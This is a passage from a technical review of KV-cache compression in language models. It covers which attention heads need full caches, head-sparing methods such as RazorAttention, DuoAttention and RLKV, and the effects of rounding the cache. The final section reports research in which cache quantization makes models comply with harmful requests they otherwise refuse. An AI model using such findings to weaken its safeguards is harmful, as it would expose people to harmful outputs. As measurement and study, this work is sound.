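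*RefineKV* also measured how much of the cache a head needs. For each query in twenty 1,024-token Wikipedia passages, it found the smallest set of cache entries that received 90% of a head's attention in Llama-3.1-8B. The four heads in each grouped-query attention group used the union of their sets. On average, one query needed 17.6% of the cache, and using only those entries changed the head's output by about 10%. The combined sets for all queries in a passage covered 96.4% of the cache. Most of the gap between the single-query and whole-passage figures remained after leaving out each query's nearest 64 tokens, so it isn't just the result of tokens attending to their neighbours.

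The 96.4% figure includes every entry that is useful to at least one query. If each query used a random 17.6% of the entries, about 17 queries would cover 96% of them, and each passage has 1,024 queries. The figure therefore doesn't show that a fixed selection misses most of what a typical query needs. In Kang and Yoo's recordings, SnapKV's fixed 128 entries received 83% of the answer's attention, even though prompts could be as long as 7,500 tokens.

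The passages were also short, and the queries came from existing text, not from text the model was generating. In long contexts, one query may need a much smaller share of the tokens. *HeteroCache* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which 4K of 128K tokens, about 3%, received over 96% of the attention.

A fixed selection is riskiest for retrieval heads, which may need an entry that is useful to only one query.

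### Which heads retrieve at each step

The retrieval score averages over many trials, which makes retrieval heads look like a fixed group. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Wu and colleagues' two conditions to each generated token separately. A head was active at a step if its largest attention weight was on a token in the needle and the model then generated that same token. The needle was a random identifier, so the model could not have memorised it.

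In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at some step, but only about 13 were active at any one step. Lin and colleagues compared these with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieved most often. The average Jaccard score, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.35. They took this low overlap as evidence that a fixed list misses much of the retrieval.

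But the score is low partly because the two sets differ in size. Even if all 13 active heads were in the top 20, it would be only $13/20 = 0.65$. If $a$ is the number of active heads, $s$ the length of the fixed list and $J$ the Jaccard score, the number of heads in both sets is

$$x = \frac{J\,(a+s)}{1+J} = \frac{0.351 \times (12.97+20)}{1.351} \approx 8.6.$$

So about two thirds of the active heads were in the top 20. The same calculation for the other models and for longer lists gives:

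| Model | Heads active at some step | Average active per step | Share of active heads in the top 20 | In the top 50 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 238 of 1,024 | 13.0 | 66% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 149 of 672 | 9.7 | 73% | 92% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 415 of 1,152 | 20.2 | 63% | 80% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 172 of 1,600 | 6.2 | 73% | 91% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 176 of 768 | 6.1 | 66% | 90% | 99% |

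The percentages are estimates, because they use the average number of active heads and the true number varies a lot from step to step. Still, they contradict the paper's claim that even longer fixed lists miss most of the active heads. The Jaccard score for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 0.12 with a list of 100, but the highest possible score at that length is 0.13.

A fixed list of 100 heads would therefore cover nearly all the retrieval in this test, but protecting them could take a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 256 key-value heads, so if each of the 100 query heads used a different one, a server would have to keep 39% of the cache intact.

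The active heads change quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jaccard score between neighbouring steps was 0.28, so about 44% of the active heads stayed active for the next token. Some of this turnover may come from the strict definition, since a tiny shift in attention can turn a hit into a miss.

Lin and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, they measured the share of a head's attention that went to the relevant facts, excluding sinks and nearby tokens. This share also rose and fell during generation, at least in the highly variable heads they plotted.

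### Knocking out the active heads

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the active heads matter. At each step, they ran the model once to see which heads were active, discarded the token, masked those heads and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed almost every needle test. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list did much less damage, as did masking random heads.

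In a second experiment, they masked a growing number of active heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20. Other heads became active in response, including an average of 4.5 to 7 from the fixed top 20, but didn't make up for the loss. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact identifier.

The paper concludes that the active heads are irreplaceable at the step where they act. The knockouts show that the model depends on these heads, but the comparison with the fixed list is uneven. The per-step method picks new heads at every step because they are about to copy the right token, and over a whole answer it can mask many more different heads than the fixed list contains. The two methods mask the same number of heads on average, but the per-step method masks more at steps where more heads are active.

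The difference was smaller in a practical test. Lin and colleagues used the attention of five heads to decide which parts of the context a model could see while it answered HotpotQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.56 when the heads were reselected each time, compared with 0.51 when the five heads were fixed. Three other models gained less than 0.02 from reselection, and Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads (0.54 against 0.50).

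Together, the results support the view that there is a stable core of retrieval heads and a larger group of heads that help with particular tokens. Wu and colleagues had already seen this pattern in Llama 2 7B. Even with a full cache, a head can be a retrieval head on average and still be inactive when a particular fact is needed.

### How a head's attention moves

A head may keep the same function but read different cache entries as the answer grows. Shi and colleagues compared the tokens each head attended to most during prefill with those it attended to most over about 100 decoding steps. The overlap stayed high for some heads and fell quickly for others.

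*WakeKV* (Ranjan, 2026) counted how often this happens. At every step, it recorded the 64 positions that received the most attention from each head. A head was classified as drifting if its typical overlap with its earlier selection fell below one half over a short window, and as persistently unstable if its average overlap, corrected for chance, stayed low throughout.

| Task | Model | Heads that drifted at least once | Persistently unstable heads |
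|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test | Qwen2.5-3B | 63% | 6.4% |
| Recall over several turns | Qwen2.5-3B | 76% | 8.5% |
| Mathematical reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85% | 2.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79% | 4.2% |

A head counted as drifting if it changed even once, and the mathematics answers could run to 2,048 tokens, so there were many chances for a change. Most heads are therefore stable most of the time, but few stay with the same entries for a whole answer. The models are also small, and none was tested on all three tasks.

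A head's attention can drift while its function stays the same. An induction head copying a long passage follows one rule throughout, but that rule moves its attention to the next token at every step. Drift still matters for the cache, because entries the server kept based on the head's earlier attention may be useless later.

Ranjan used the recordings to simulate what a server would lose by permanently deleting entries. Two simulated servers each kept the pages that each head had used most recently. The first moved the remaining pages to the computer's main memory and fetched them back when needed, while the second deleted them. On the needle test with Qwen2.5-3B and 32 pages per head, a page the head needed was missing 19% of the time on the first server and 40% of the time on the second. Fetching pages back gave fewer misses in 19 of 20 comparisons. Since a fetched page helps only if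 the head needs it again, heads must often return to entries they had stopped reading.

The miss rate in the simulation also depended heavily on the task. Under a simplified version of SnapKV, heads missed 37% to 50% of the pages they needed on the Qwen needle test, but only 0.5% to 2.1% in mathematical reasoning with the 8B model. SnapKV keeps all the text the model generates, which in reasoning is most of the text a head might need.

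These misses are in recorded attention, so they can't be converted into a number of wrong answers. In one test on real hardware, Mistral-7B kept 97.4% of its LongBench score under the reversible method while generating text 1.34 times as fast. The comparison was with another system that manages the cache head by head, not with a full cache, and it used only 120 examples.

A server would benefit from knowing in advance which entries a head was about to need. The best of the simple attention signals that Ranjan tried caught 41% to 70% of these moments, but only 8% to 20% of its alarms were correct. Lin and colleagues did better with a small network that identified the active heads from the model's final internal state, scoring 0.83 out of 1 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the model reaches that state only after all its heads have run, which is too late to fetch anything for the same step.

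A head may also behave differently on different texts. Xu and colleagues found heads in Llama-3.1-8B that put nearly all their attention on a single token for one input and spread it in varying ways for another. A researcher who records heads on one kind of prompt can therefore underestimate how much of the cache those heads need on another kind.

### Rounded caches

All these recordings concern cache entries that a server deletes or doesn't read. Kang and Yoo, Lin and colleagues, and Ranjan did not measure how rounding the cache changes each head's attention, and the error figures that Liu and colleagues published for KIVI are averages over layers and heads. This evidence therefore can't show whether rounding disturbs retrieval or induction heads more than other heads.

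This gap matters because operators are more likely to use an FP8 cache than to delete entries. The same recordings could help fill it. A researcher could save the queries, keys and values from a full-cache run, round the keys and values, and recompute every head's attention and output. The test should use the serving engine's own attention kernel, because the large FP8 loss that Kübler and colleagues found on Hopper GPUs came from imprecise summation, which rounding the saved vectors alone would not reproduce.

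### After the text diverges

A recorded full-cache run can't show how the model behaves when it generates from a compressed cache. Missing entries change the queries in higher layers and the keys and values that the model stores for the new token. Once the model generates a different token, the later recorded queries come from text that the served model never produced.

Answers generated from a compressed cache can diverge from full-cache answers very early. Kang and Yoo tested Lookahead Q-Cache, in which the model first writes a 16-token trial answer from a SnapKV-compressed cache. The method uses the queries from that trial to decide which cache entries to keep for the real answer. On 12 prompts, the trial matched the full-cache answer for 5.1 tokens on average. On GovReport, it diverged after one to eight tokens.

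The queries changed as well. Compared with SnapKV, choosing entries with the trial's queries lowered the missed mass by only 1.2%, while using queries from the real full-cache answer lowered it by 18.7%. SnapKV's average missed mass of 16.7% therefore measures how well its selection would fit the full-cache answer, but the compressed model's answer may diverge from it after a few tokens.

Full-cache measurements could overstate or understate how much a model needs the evicted entries. A model that has started an answer from the surviving entries may keep using them and need the missing ones less, or it may make a mistake and need the deleted passage to correct it. Different heads may also take over. When Lin and colleagues masked some retrieval heads, others became active, and a recording of a run without masking would not have shown those other heads retrieving at that step.

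A full-cache recording can rule out damage from deletion more easily than it can prove it. If no head attends to the deleted entries at any step, the served model computes the same outputs and generates the same answer, so the recording remains valid throughout. If some heads do attend to them, the recording shows where the first changes will occur, but measuring the later effects requires a run with the compressed cache.

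## Experiments that compress some heads and spare others

Some compression methods shrink the caches of heads chosen by function and leave the other heads' caches alone. Because the model then answers using the compressed cache, these methods test head findings more directly than a recorded full-cache run does. If a small group of heads does most of a model's long-distance retrieval, shrinking every other head's cache should do little harm, while shrinking that group's cache should make the answers much worse.

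Both predictions have largely come true, which is the best evidence so far that head-level findings carry over to a compressed cache. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the heads were labeled. Some methods label heads in ordinary research runs, while others learn the labels by compressing heads and measuring the damage.

### RazorAttention and HeadKV: labels from research runs

Wu and colleagues suggested that only retrieval heads need the full cache. Two papers from 2024 tested versions of this idea on models that are now old.

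*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures two scores for every head on a string of random tokens repeated four times. The induction score is the head's attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The echo score is its attention to the earlier occurrence itself. The 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores keep the whole cache. Every other head keeps four sink tokens and the latest 4,000 tokens or the latest fifth of the text, whichever is longer. It also gets one "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the deleted keys and values.

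On prompts of 20,000 tokens or more, this leaves $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the cache. On an 8,000-token prompt, the other heads keep half the text, so about 58% of the cache remains and the test is much easier.

A control experiment shows that the choice of heads matters. On a question-answering task, the model scored 46.9 with a full cache and 40.8 when every head kept only the latest 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache to the labelled heads raised the score to 45.5, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Restoring it to randomly chosen heads instead gave a score of 40.7. The labels came from random tokens, yet they predicted which heads mattered for questions about real documents.

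In a needle test, Qwen1.5-7B's score rose each time RazorAttention spared more induction heads, so the 14% cutoff isn't a natural boundary. The model scored 69.5 with 5% of heads spared for induction, 78.4 with 8%, 84.6 with 11% and 86.6 with 14%, compared with 87.1 for the full cache.

Tang and colleagues also found that needle scores fell without the compensation token, whereas Kang and Yoo found that similar substitutes didn't help SnapKV. Both results may be right. An average can't replace an exact string, but under RazorAttention the heads that copy exact strings keep their full cache, so the compensation token may only need to keep the other heads' outputs near their usual level. If so, those heads do use distant text, but only in averaged form.

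Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, introduced HeadKV, which sets each head's cache budget by its score instead of dividing heads into two classes. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score is zero for most heads, so it can't rank them. Fu and colleagues therefore wrote needles that require some reasoning. In one, the model must work out which of two people is younger and report that person's favourite thing. A head's score is the sum of its attention to the correct answer, even where the head attends more to another token.

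If $n$ is the average budget, $N$ the number of heads and $S_h$ head $h$'s share of the total score, its budget is

$$n_h = n\left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) + S_h \cdot \frac{nN}{\beta}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much of the total goes into a shared pool. With 1,024 heads, an average of 128 entries per head and $\beta = 2$, every head gets 64 entries and the pool holds 65,536. A head with 1% of the total score gets 655 entries from the pool, for a budget of 719. Each head then fills its budget using SnapKV's votes.

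The table gives Llama-3-8B's average score on six LongBench question-answering tasks.

| How the budget is divided | 128 entries per head | 1,024 entries per head |
|---|---|---|
| Equally (SnapKV) | 26.43 | 31.65 |
| By the original retrieval score | 30.38 | 32.68 |
| By the retrieval-reasoning score | 32.00 | 32.95 |
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.90 |

With 1,024 entries, HeadKV slightly beat the full cache, but equal budgets for all heads also came within 1.3 points of the full cache, so this result is weak evidence about the heads. With 128 entries, about 1.5% of an average prompt, the head labels mattered much more. Allocating by the original retrieval score recovered 61% of the loss, and allocating by the newer score recovered 86%. These figures slightly overstate HeadKV's performance, because Fu and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and reported the best result.

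### DuoAttention: labels learned by compressing heads

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, define retrieval heads by their response to compression. A head counts as one if limiting it to sink tokens and recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. To find these heads, they froze the model's weights and gave each key-value head a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of the head's output:

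$$o = g\, o_{\text{full}} + (1 - g)\, o_{\text{window}}.$$

Every gate starts at 1. In the training task, the model repeats ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in a long text. Training minimises the squared difference between the gated model's final states and the original model's at the passkey tokens, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the gates. The penalty pushes a gate towards zero unless closing it would increase that difference too much. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep their full cache. In the long-context tests, the other heads kept 64 sink tokens and 256 recent tokens.

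A long-context version of Llama-2-7B performed about as well when only 25% of its heads kept a full cache as when all of them did. A long-context version of Llama-3-8B needed a full cache in 50% of its key-value heads, and could then find needles in texts of up to about a million tokens.

Grouped-query attention probably explains much of the difference. A key-value head must keep its full cache if any query head in its group needs it. If 15% of query heads needed the full cache and were scattered at random, $1 - 0.85^4 = 48\%$ of groups of four would contain at least one. In groups of seven, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the share would be 68%.

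Unlike SnapKV, DuoAttention can also alter prefill. When a server processes a long prompt in chunks, the shrunk heads drop their older entries after each chunk, so in the next chunk they can attend to earlier text only through sink tokens and recent tokens. A patching experiment on a prompt longer than one chunk may therefore not describe even the served model's prefill.

In a passkey test on Mistral-7B, DuoAttention's learned gates identified the heads to spare much better than attention patterns did. DuoAttention measures the effect of compression and uses the result to choose which heads to spare. Its success shows that the measurement generalises from passkeys to other tasks. Unlike RazorAttention, though, it doesn't take a finding from research runs with a full cache and test it under compression.

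### RLKV: finding the heads that reasoning needs

Labels based on retrieval work less well for models that reason at length before answering. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models of the same size. The chat models' scores were fairly stable under DuoAttention and two token-eviction methods, while the reasoning models' scores fell sharply. DuoAttention's training compares a model's outputs with and without compression over a fixed passage, so it can't capture how small errors build up over thousands of generated tokens.

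Their method, RLKV, uses the same kind of gate but trains it by reinforcement learning on complete answers:

1. The model, with its weights frozen and its gates partly closed, writes four solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. Each solution earns a reward for a correct final answer. Training compares each reward with the average of the four and moves the gates in the direction that makes the better solutions more likely.
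3. A penalty on the average gate pushes all the gates towards zero.
4. After 185 training steps, the key-value heads with the highest gates keep their full cache. In the main tests, the others keep 16 sinks and the latest 64 tokens.

This training can collapse. If all four solutions fail, their rewards are equal, so the comparison in step 2 gives no signal. The penalty still keeps closing gates, which makes the model even worse. Du and colleagues prevent this by training only on problems that the full-cache model can solve and by switching the penalty off whenever the average reward falls below about one half.

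The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-R1, a version of Llama trained to reason. GSM8K, Math500 and AIME 2024 are mathematics tests, in increasing order of difficulty. MBPP tests Python programming, and LongReason uses contexts of 70K tokens.

| Test | Full cache | 20% of heads shrunk | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 47.4 |
| Math500 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 49.6 |
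| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 62.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 51.8 | 6.0 |
| LongReason | 49.3 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 15.0 |

With 40% of its heads shrunk, this model loses almost nothing, and its gain on AIME is one problem out of 30. With 60% shrunk, the losses are no longer small, but RLKV still does better than DuoAttention, which scored 69.0 on Math500 and 35.3 on LongReason. The paper's headline range of 20% to 60% covers different tasks and models. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking lost only two points on Math500 with 60% of its heads shrunk, while Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 tolerated shrinking only 20% on AIME and MBPP.

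The labels generalise fairly well. RLKV learned them from mathematics solutions of at most 8K tokens, and they still worked on Python programming and on contexts almost nine times as long.

With 80% of its key-value heads compressed, Llama keeps a full cache in only 51 of 256, and its performance collapses. All the other methods Du and colleagues tested also broke down at this level. The heads with the highest gates are therefore necessary but not sufficient for reasoning, at least when the other heads can attend to only 80 tokens.

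A wider window reduces the damage. On Math500, with a full-cache score of 80.8 in this set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B-R1 scored as follows:

| What each shrunk head keeps | 20% shrunk | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sinks, 64 recent tokens | 78.2 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| 32 sinks, 128 recent tokens | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| 64 sinks, 256 recent tokens | 79.8 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

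Differences of two or three points may be noise, since this model's full-cache score on Math500 ranged from 79.4 to 83.0 across the paper's experiments, but the 24-point gain in the last column is far too large to be noise. The average full-cache answer was about 3,000 tokens, so the wider window raises memory use from about 22% of the full cache to 29%. Many of the "compressible" heads evidently need text from a few hundred tokens back. Whether a head counts as reasoning-critical therefore depends partly on how much of the cache the other heads keep.

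Du and colleagues then reversed the procedure and compressed the highest-ranked heads first. In two of the three models, accuracy fell much faster when they compressed RLKV's reasoning-critical heads than when they compressed DuoAttention's retrieval heads or random ones. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, compressing the retrieval heads reduced accuracy about as much as compressing the reasoning-critical heads.

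The type of failure also depended on which heads were shrunk. On problems that the full-cache model had solved, shrinking retrieval heads mostly produced overlong answers, with the model reasoning fluently until it hit the length limit. Shrinking reasoning-critical heads mostly produced endless repetition and wrong answers. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking didn't follow this pattern on two tests at 80%.

Du and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the two groups do different jobs. But another of their results shows that DuoAttention, which spares the retrieval heads, also tends to produce overlong answers, so this kind of failure can occur whether those heads lose their cache or keep it. Perhaps mild damage slows a chain of reasoning and severe damage breaks it. Shrinking the reasoning-critical heads usually did more damage, so severity alone could explain the contrast. Comparing the two groups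 at the same loss of accuracy would help separate these explanations.

RLKV is also closer to deployment than most eviction methods. The labels are fixed in advance, so the server doesn't need attention weights. Each shrunk head has a small, constant-size buffer, which makes it easy to free memory. In a modified version of the SGLang engine, shrinking 40% of the heads made Llama 1.56 times as fast without lowering its Math500 score. Shrinking 60% made it 2.06 times as fast but lowered the score by 5.6 points. The modified engine can't yet reuse prompt prefixes between requests.

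### Reversing the choice of heads

A head-level finding predicts that a model will score well when the server spares the right heads from compression and badly when it spares the wrong ones. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SGD-KV* with a new way of classifying heads. They joined several documents, asked the model to list keywords for each, and scored every head by its attention from a generated keyword back to the same word in the right document. They call the high-scoring heads summarization heads.

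The next experiment used MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve information from a long conversation. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned for long contexts. Heads without a full cache kept only 1,024 tokens from the start and 1,024 from the end.

| Key-value heads with a full cache | 8K tokens | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Top 25% by summarization score | 92.1 | 70.6 | 79.6 |
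| Bottom 75% by summarization score | 45.6 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Top 25% by HeadKV's retrieval-reasoning score | 97.1 | 85.8 | 89.8 |

At 64K and 128K tokens, sparing the top quarter of heads gave scores at least eight times as high as sparing the other three quarters, with about a third of the cache, so total memory can't explain the difference. Together with RazorAttention's random-head control, this is strong evidence that the labels identify heads with a causal role. Researchers used attention measured with a full cache to predict which heads needed distant text, and when they changed the cache, the model succeeded or failed largely as predicted.

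Some labels also help on tasks unlike the one that produced them. HeadKV's fixed labels came from questions about people's favourite things, and Go and Park tested them on tool calling, where the model has to write correct calls to software functions. In the hardest category, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67 with a full cache, 4 with SnapKV and 43 with HeadKV at the same memory budget. On a Python programming test, the scores were 69.5, 37.8 and 65.2. HeadKV recovered more than half of SnapKV's loss in tool calling and most of it in programming.

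*RCSTAT* (Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one score per head both to decide what to evict and to trace generated text back to its source in the prompt. The tracing needs only 2% of the heads. The paper presents eviction and tracing as separate applications. A combined test would compress the cache, then check whether the same heads still trace the text to the right source.

### Labels vary with the task and the method

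The case is weaker because the head labels depend partly on the task used to score them. Liu and colleagues found that the top 20% of heads were largely the same whether scored on retrieval, retrieval-reasoning or summarization, but that the heads ranked between 20% and 60% differed. There seems to be a shared core of heads that read distant text, along with other heads whose importance depends on the task. Findings about the core are more likely to carry over than findings about the rest.

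The best way to label heads also depends on how the server uses the labels. In the table above, the retrieval-reasoning score did better than the summarization score when a quarter of the heads kept their full cache. The order reversed when Liu and colleagues gave each head a cache budget proportional to its score. At 128K tokens, budgets based on the summarization score gave a benchmark result of 87.2, compared with 74.8 for the retrieval-reasoning score. A better benchmark result is therefore evidence about the combination of label and budget rule, and only indirectly about what the heads do.

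In the same paper, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen before testing it. HeadKV did worse with labels recomputed on the fine-tuned model than with labels from the original model, so they kept the original labels. This is evidence against treating the labels as facts about a particular model. If they measured each head's function accurately, labels from the model under test should have worked at least as well.

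Labels based on attention may also miss some heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) distinguishes attending to a passage from writing useful information into the output. It predicts that, when an answer paraphrases its source, budgets based on attention will give too little cache to the heads that write this information. The paper has not tested this prediction, but proposes to do so by replacing the attention score at a fixed budget.

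Go and Park avoid fixed labels. Their method, PeekKV, lets the model generate until its first token with real content, skipping punctuation and programming keywords, and then gives more cache to groups whose heads attend strongly to a single position in the prompt. With 10% of the cache, it scored 89.9 on RULER, compared with 80.6 for HeadKV and 93.9 for the full cache. When Go and Park instead used the end of the prompt to choose which heads got more cache, the score fell by more than ten points. Using it to choose which tokens to keep lowered the score by less than one point. The choice of heads matters, but the best choice differs between requests and between prefill and decode. In the hardest tool-calling category, PeekKV scored 40, slightly below HeadKV's 43, so fixed labels aren't always worse.

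An unequal cache budget can also improve scores without any theory of what heads do. *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures each head's highest attention score near the end of the prompt and gives *less* cache to heads with high peaks, because a few entries receive most of their attention. PeekKV gives such heads *more*. The two rules don't directly contradict each other, because the methods measure attention at different moments and ChampionKV divides its budget only within each layer. Both beat SnapKV's equal budgets, although ChampionKV's gains were clear only on a 70B model. A higher score from unequal budgets therefore doesn't show that the favoured heads have a special function. Testing random and reversed choices of heads gives much better evidence of that.

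### The same answers by a different route

RLKV's training rewards a correct final answer, regardless of how the model reached it. DuoAttention's training is stricter because it compares the model's final-layer states with the original ones, but any combination of heads that reproduces those states meets its objective. Neither method checks whether individual heads still have the effects they had in the research run.

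There are signs that compression changes how the model reaches its answers. Du and colleagues compared the lengths of answers that were correct both with the full cache and after compression. Under DuoAttention, the model often needed many more tokens to reach the same result. RLKV raised Qwen-3-4B-Thinking's score on Math500 from 77.6 to 83.2 with 40% of its heads compressed, which means that at least 28 of the 500 answers changed from wrong to right. The model was plainly not doing the same computation with less memory, although compression would look harmless or even helpful if judged by the score alone.

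A spared head has a complete cache, but it still receives different inputs because every compressed head in the layers below it has altered the residual stream.

HeadKV offers less protection than RazorAttention or DuoAttention, because a favoured head gets more cache entries but may still lose the one it needs. Liu and colleagues measured this by choosing the entries before the model processed the final question. At 128K tokens, HeadKV's score on MRCR fell from 74.8 to 52.6, and their own method's score fell from 87.2 to 77.6.

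### Spared heads may lose their backups

A server that gives every known retrieval head a full cache also protects findings about those heads, because they can still read every token they read in the research run. If the findings hold on that server, we still know little about whether they would hold under a method that ignores head roles, such as SnapKV. Findings about other functions don't get this protection. Fu and colleagues suggest giving extra cache to heads associated with truthfulness, but only as future work. A researcher who monitors a head for a safety-relevant purpose can't assume that a method that spares heads labeled for retrieval or mathematics will also spare that one.

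Sparing selected heads can also change what a knockout of those heads would show. Backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, do little in a normal run, so an attention-based label may rank them low. Learned gates can also miss them. Suppose either of two heads can supply the same fact. Closing one gate lowers the penalty and barely changes the output, so training favors closing it. Tiny differences between the heads may determine which gate stays open. The method then treats the other head as compressible, although it could have done the retrieval if the first had failed.

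The spared head may matter more in the served model than a knockout in the research run would suggest, because its backup heads in the served model can't read distant text. This partly helps anyone monitoring the spared head, since the model has fewer ways to retrieve a fact without it. But the model is also less likely to recover if that head misses a fact.

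## Behavioural tests under compressed caches

Most evaluations of cache compression compare only a model's outputs with and without compression. The pattern of errors sometimes suggests which information the attention heads could no longer access. But different internal faults can produce the same wrong answer, and a model can reach the same right answer in more than one way.

### Accuracy as more of the cache is deleted

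Hwang and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the prompt's cache entries before the model answered. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores under SnapKV and their own method, which is designed to delete the entries that least affect the model's next-token probabilities.

| Share of entries deleted | LongBench, SnapKV | RULER with 16K tokens, SnapKV | RULER with 16K tokens, Hwang and colleagues' method |
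|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| 25% | 45.2 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| 75% | 38.2 | 45.8 | 66.3 |
| 90% | 29.5 | 28.8 | 52.5 |

Deleting half the cache with SnapKV lowered the LongBench score by 3.9 points and the RULER score by 10.9. LongBench includes summarization, classification and code completion, which depend less on any single cache entry than RULER's needle tests do.

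The tasks within LongBench differ in a similar way. With 90% of entries deleted, the score for finding the right passage in an English text fell from 91.0 to 39.5, but the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell only from 89.2 to 71.4. One would expect this difference if retrieval heads were losing their entries, because Wu and colleagues found that masking those heads makes little difference when a model answers from what it learned in training. However, MultiFieldQA doesn't fit this pattern well, because its questions are about the contents of documents and its English score also fell by only about a fifth, from 55.0 to 43.7.

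The share of cache entries deleted is a poor predictor of performance on its own. With 90% deleted, the same model scored 28.8 or 52.5 on RULER, depending on which entries were kept.

Hwang and colleagues also tested how well changes inside the heads predict changes in the output. They deleted many sets of cache entries and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the full cache. This shift had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the attention that SnapKV's rule gave the deleted entries, 0.53 with the total error in the heads' outputs, and 0.77 with an estimate of how those errors combine to alter the prediction. The size of the change in the heads' outputs is therefore only a moderate guide to how much the model's predictions change.

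A separate experiment left the prompt's cache intact and compressed only the cache for the text the model generated. When SnapKV made that part of the cache 12 times smaller, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 16.8 points on Math500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer and 25.4 points with a limit of 8,192. The paper attributes the larger loss to errors building up over longer answers. But the score with the compressed cache fell from 64.8 to 58.8 when the limit rose, which is odd because a higher limit can't worsen an answer the model had already finished under the lower one.

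### Accuracy with a rounded cache

Rounding has less predictable effects than deletion. *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's RULER score fell from 84.2 to 47.8 with one-bit keys and values. Three or four bits can be enough for retrieval. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) tested models on retrieving several values from a long text. With KIVI, models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 89.0, 100 and 98.5 at four bits, and 86.4, 99.3 and 98.3 at three.

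Other models fail at four bits. In *SAW-INT4* (2026), simple four-bit rounding reduced every reported score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to almost zero, while GLM-4.7 lost only 0.7 points on average. Rotating the vectors before rounding, which spreads outliers across many channels, restored most of Qwen's accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the software. The four-bit format in *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) came within half a point of a 16-bit cache on two Qwen3 models, whereas TensorRT-LLM's four-bit format lost over five points on retrieval.

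*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, 2026) examines one of these failures. Reasoning models from the Qwen2 family can collapse even with an 8-bit (FP8) cache. In their first layer, the keys share a large constant offset, nearly all of which comes from a learned bias term. The offset cancels in the softmax, but rounding the keys with the offset included leaves too little precision to represent the differences between them.

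With FP8, keeping only the first layer's cache at 16 bits restored accuracy. A Llama model with the same reasoning training but no such bias term didn't collapse. Zhang found no significant loss at four bits in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters after protecting the first layer and making a few other corrections.

### Refusals lost to rounding

Accuracy tests can miss changes in behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models and counted how many harmful requests each refused with a 16-bit cache but complied with after the cache was rounded to fewer bits. At four bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a standard set of 520 requests, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% at four bits and 58.1% at two.

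They argue that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal state. If those directions carry little of the state's total energy, rounding errors can overwhelm them while barely affecting the average prediction. Earlier research supports the claim that refusal depends on a few directions, but their low energy is an assumption that would explain the size of the effect.

Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at four bits. This is weak evidence that safety is especially fragile, because at six bits the model's perplexity was already 1,803 times its normal level and its score for following ordinary instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. As in Zhang's tests, much of the damage came from the first layer. Rounding that layer alone to three bits removed 68.8% of refusals. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits and rounding the rest to four cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9%. When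 Xu and colleagues chose the two protected layers by attention instead, the loss was still 88.9%.

In Mistral-7B, the better example of a hidden failure, rounding any one of 12 of the 32 layers to three bits removed more than 10% of refusals, so the weakness is not confined to a single layer.

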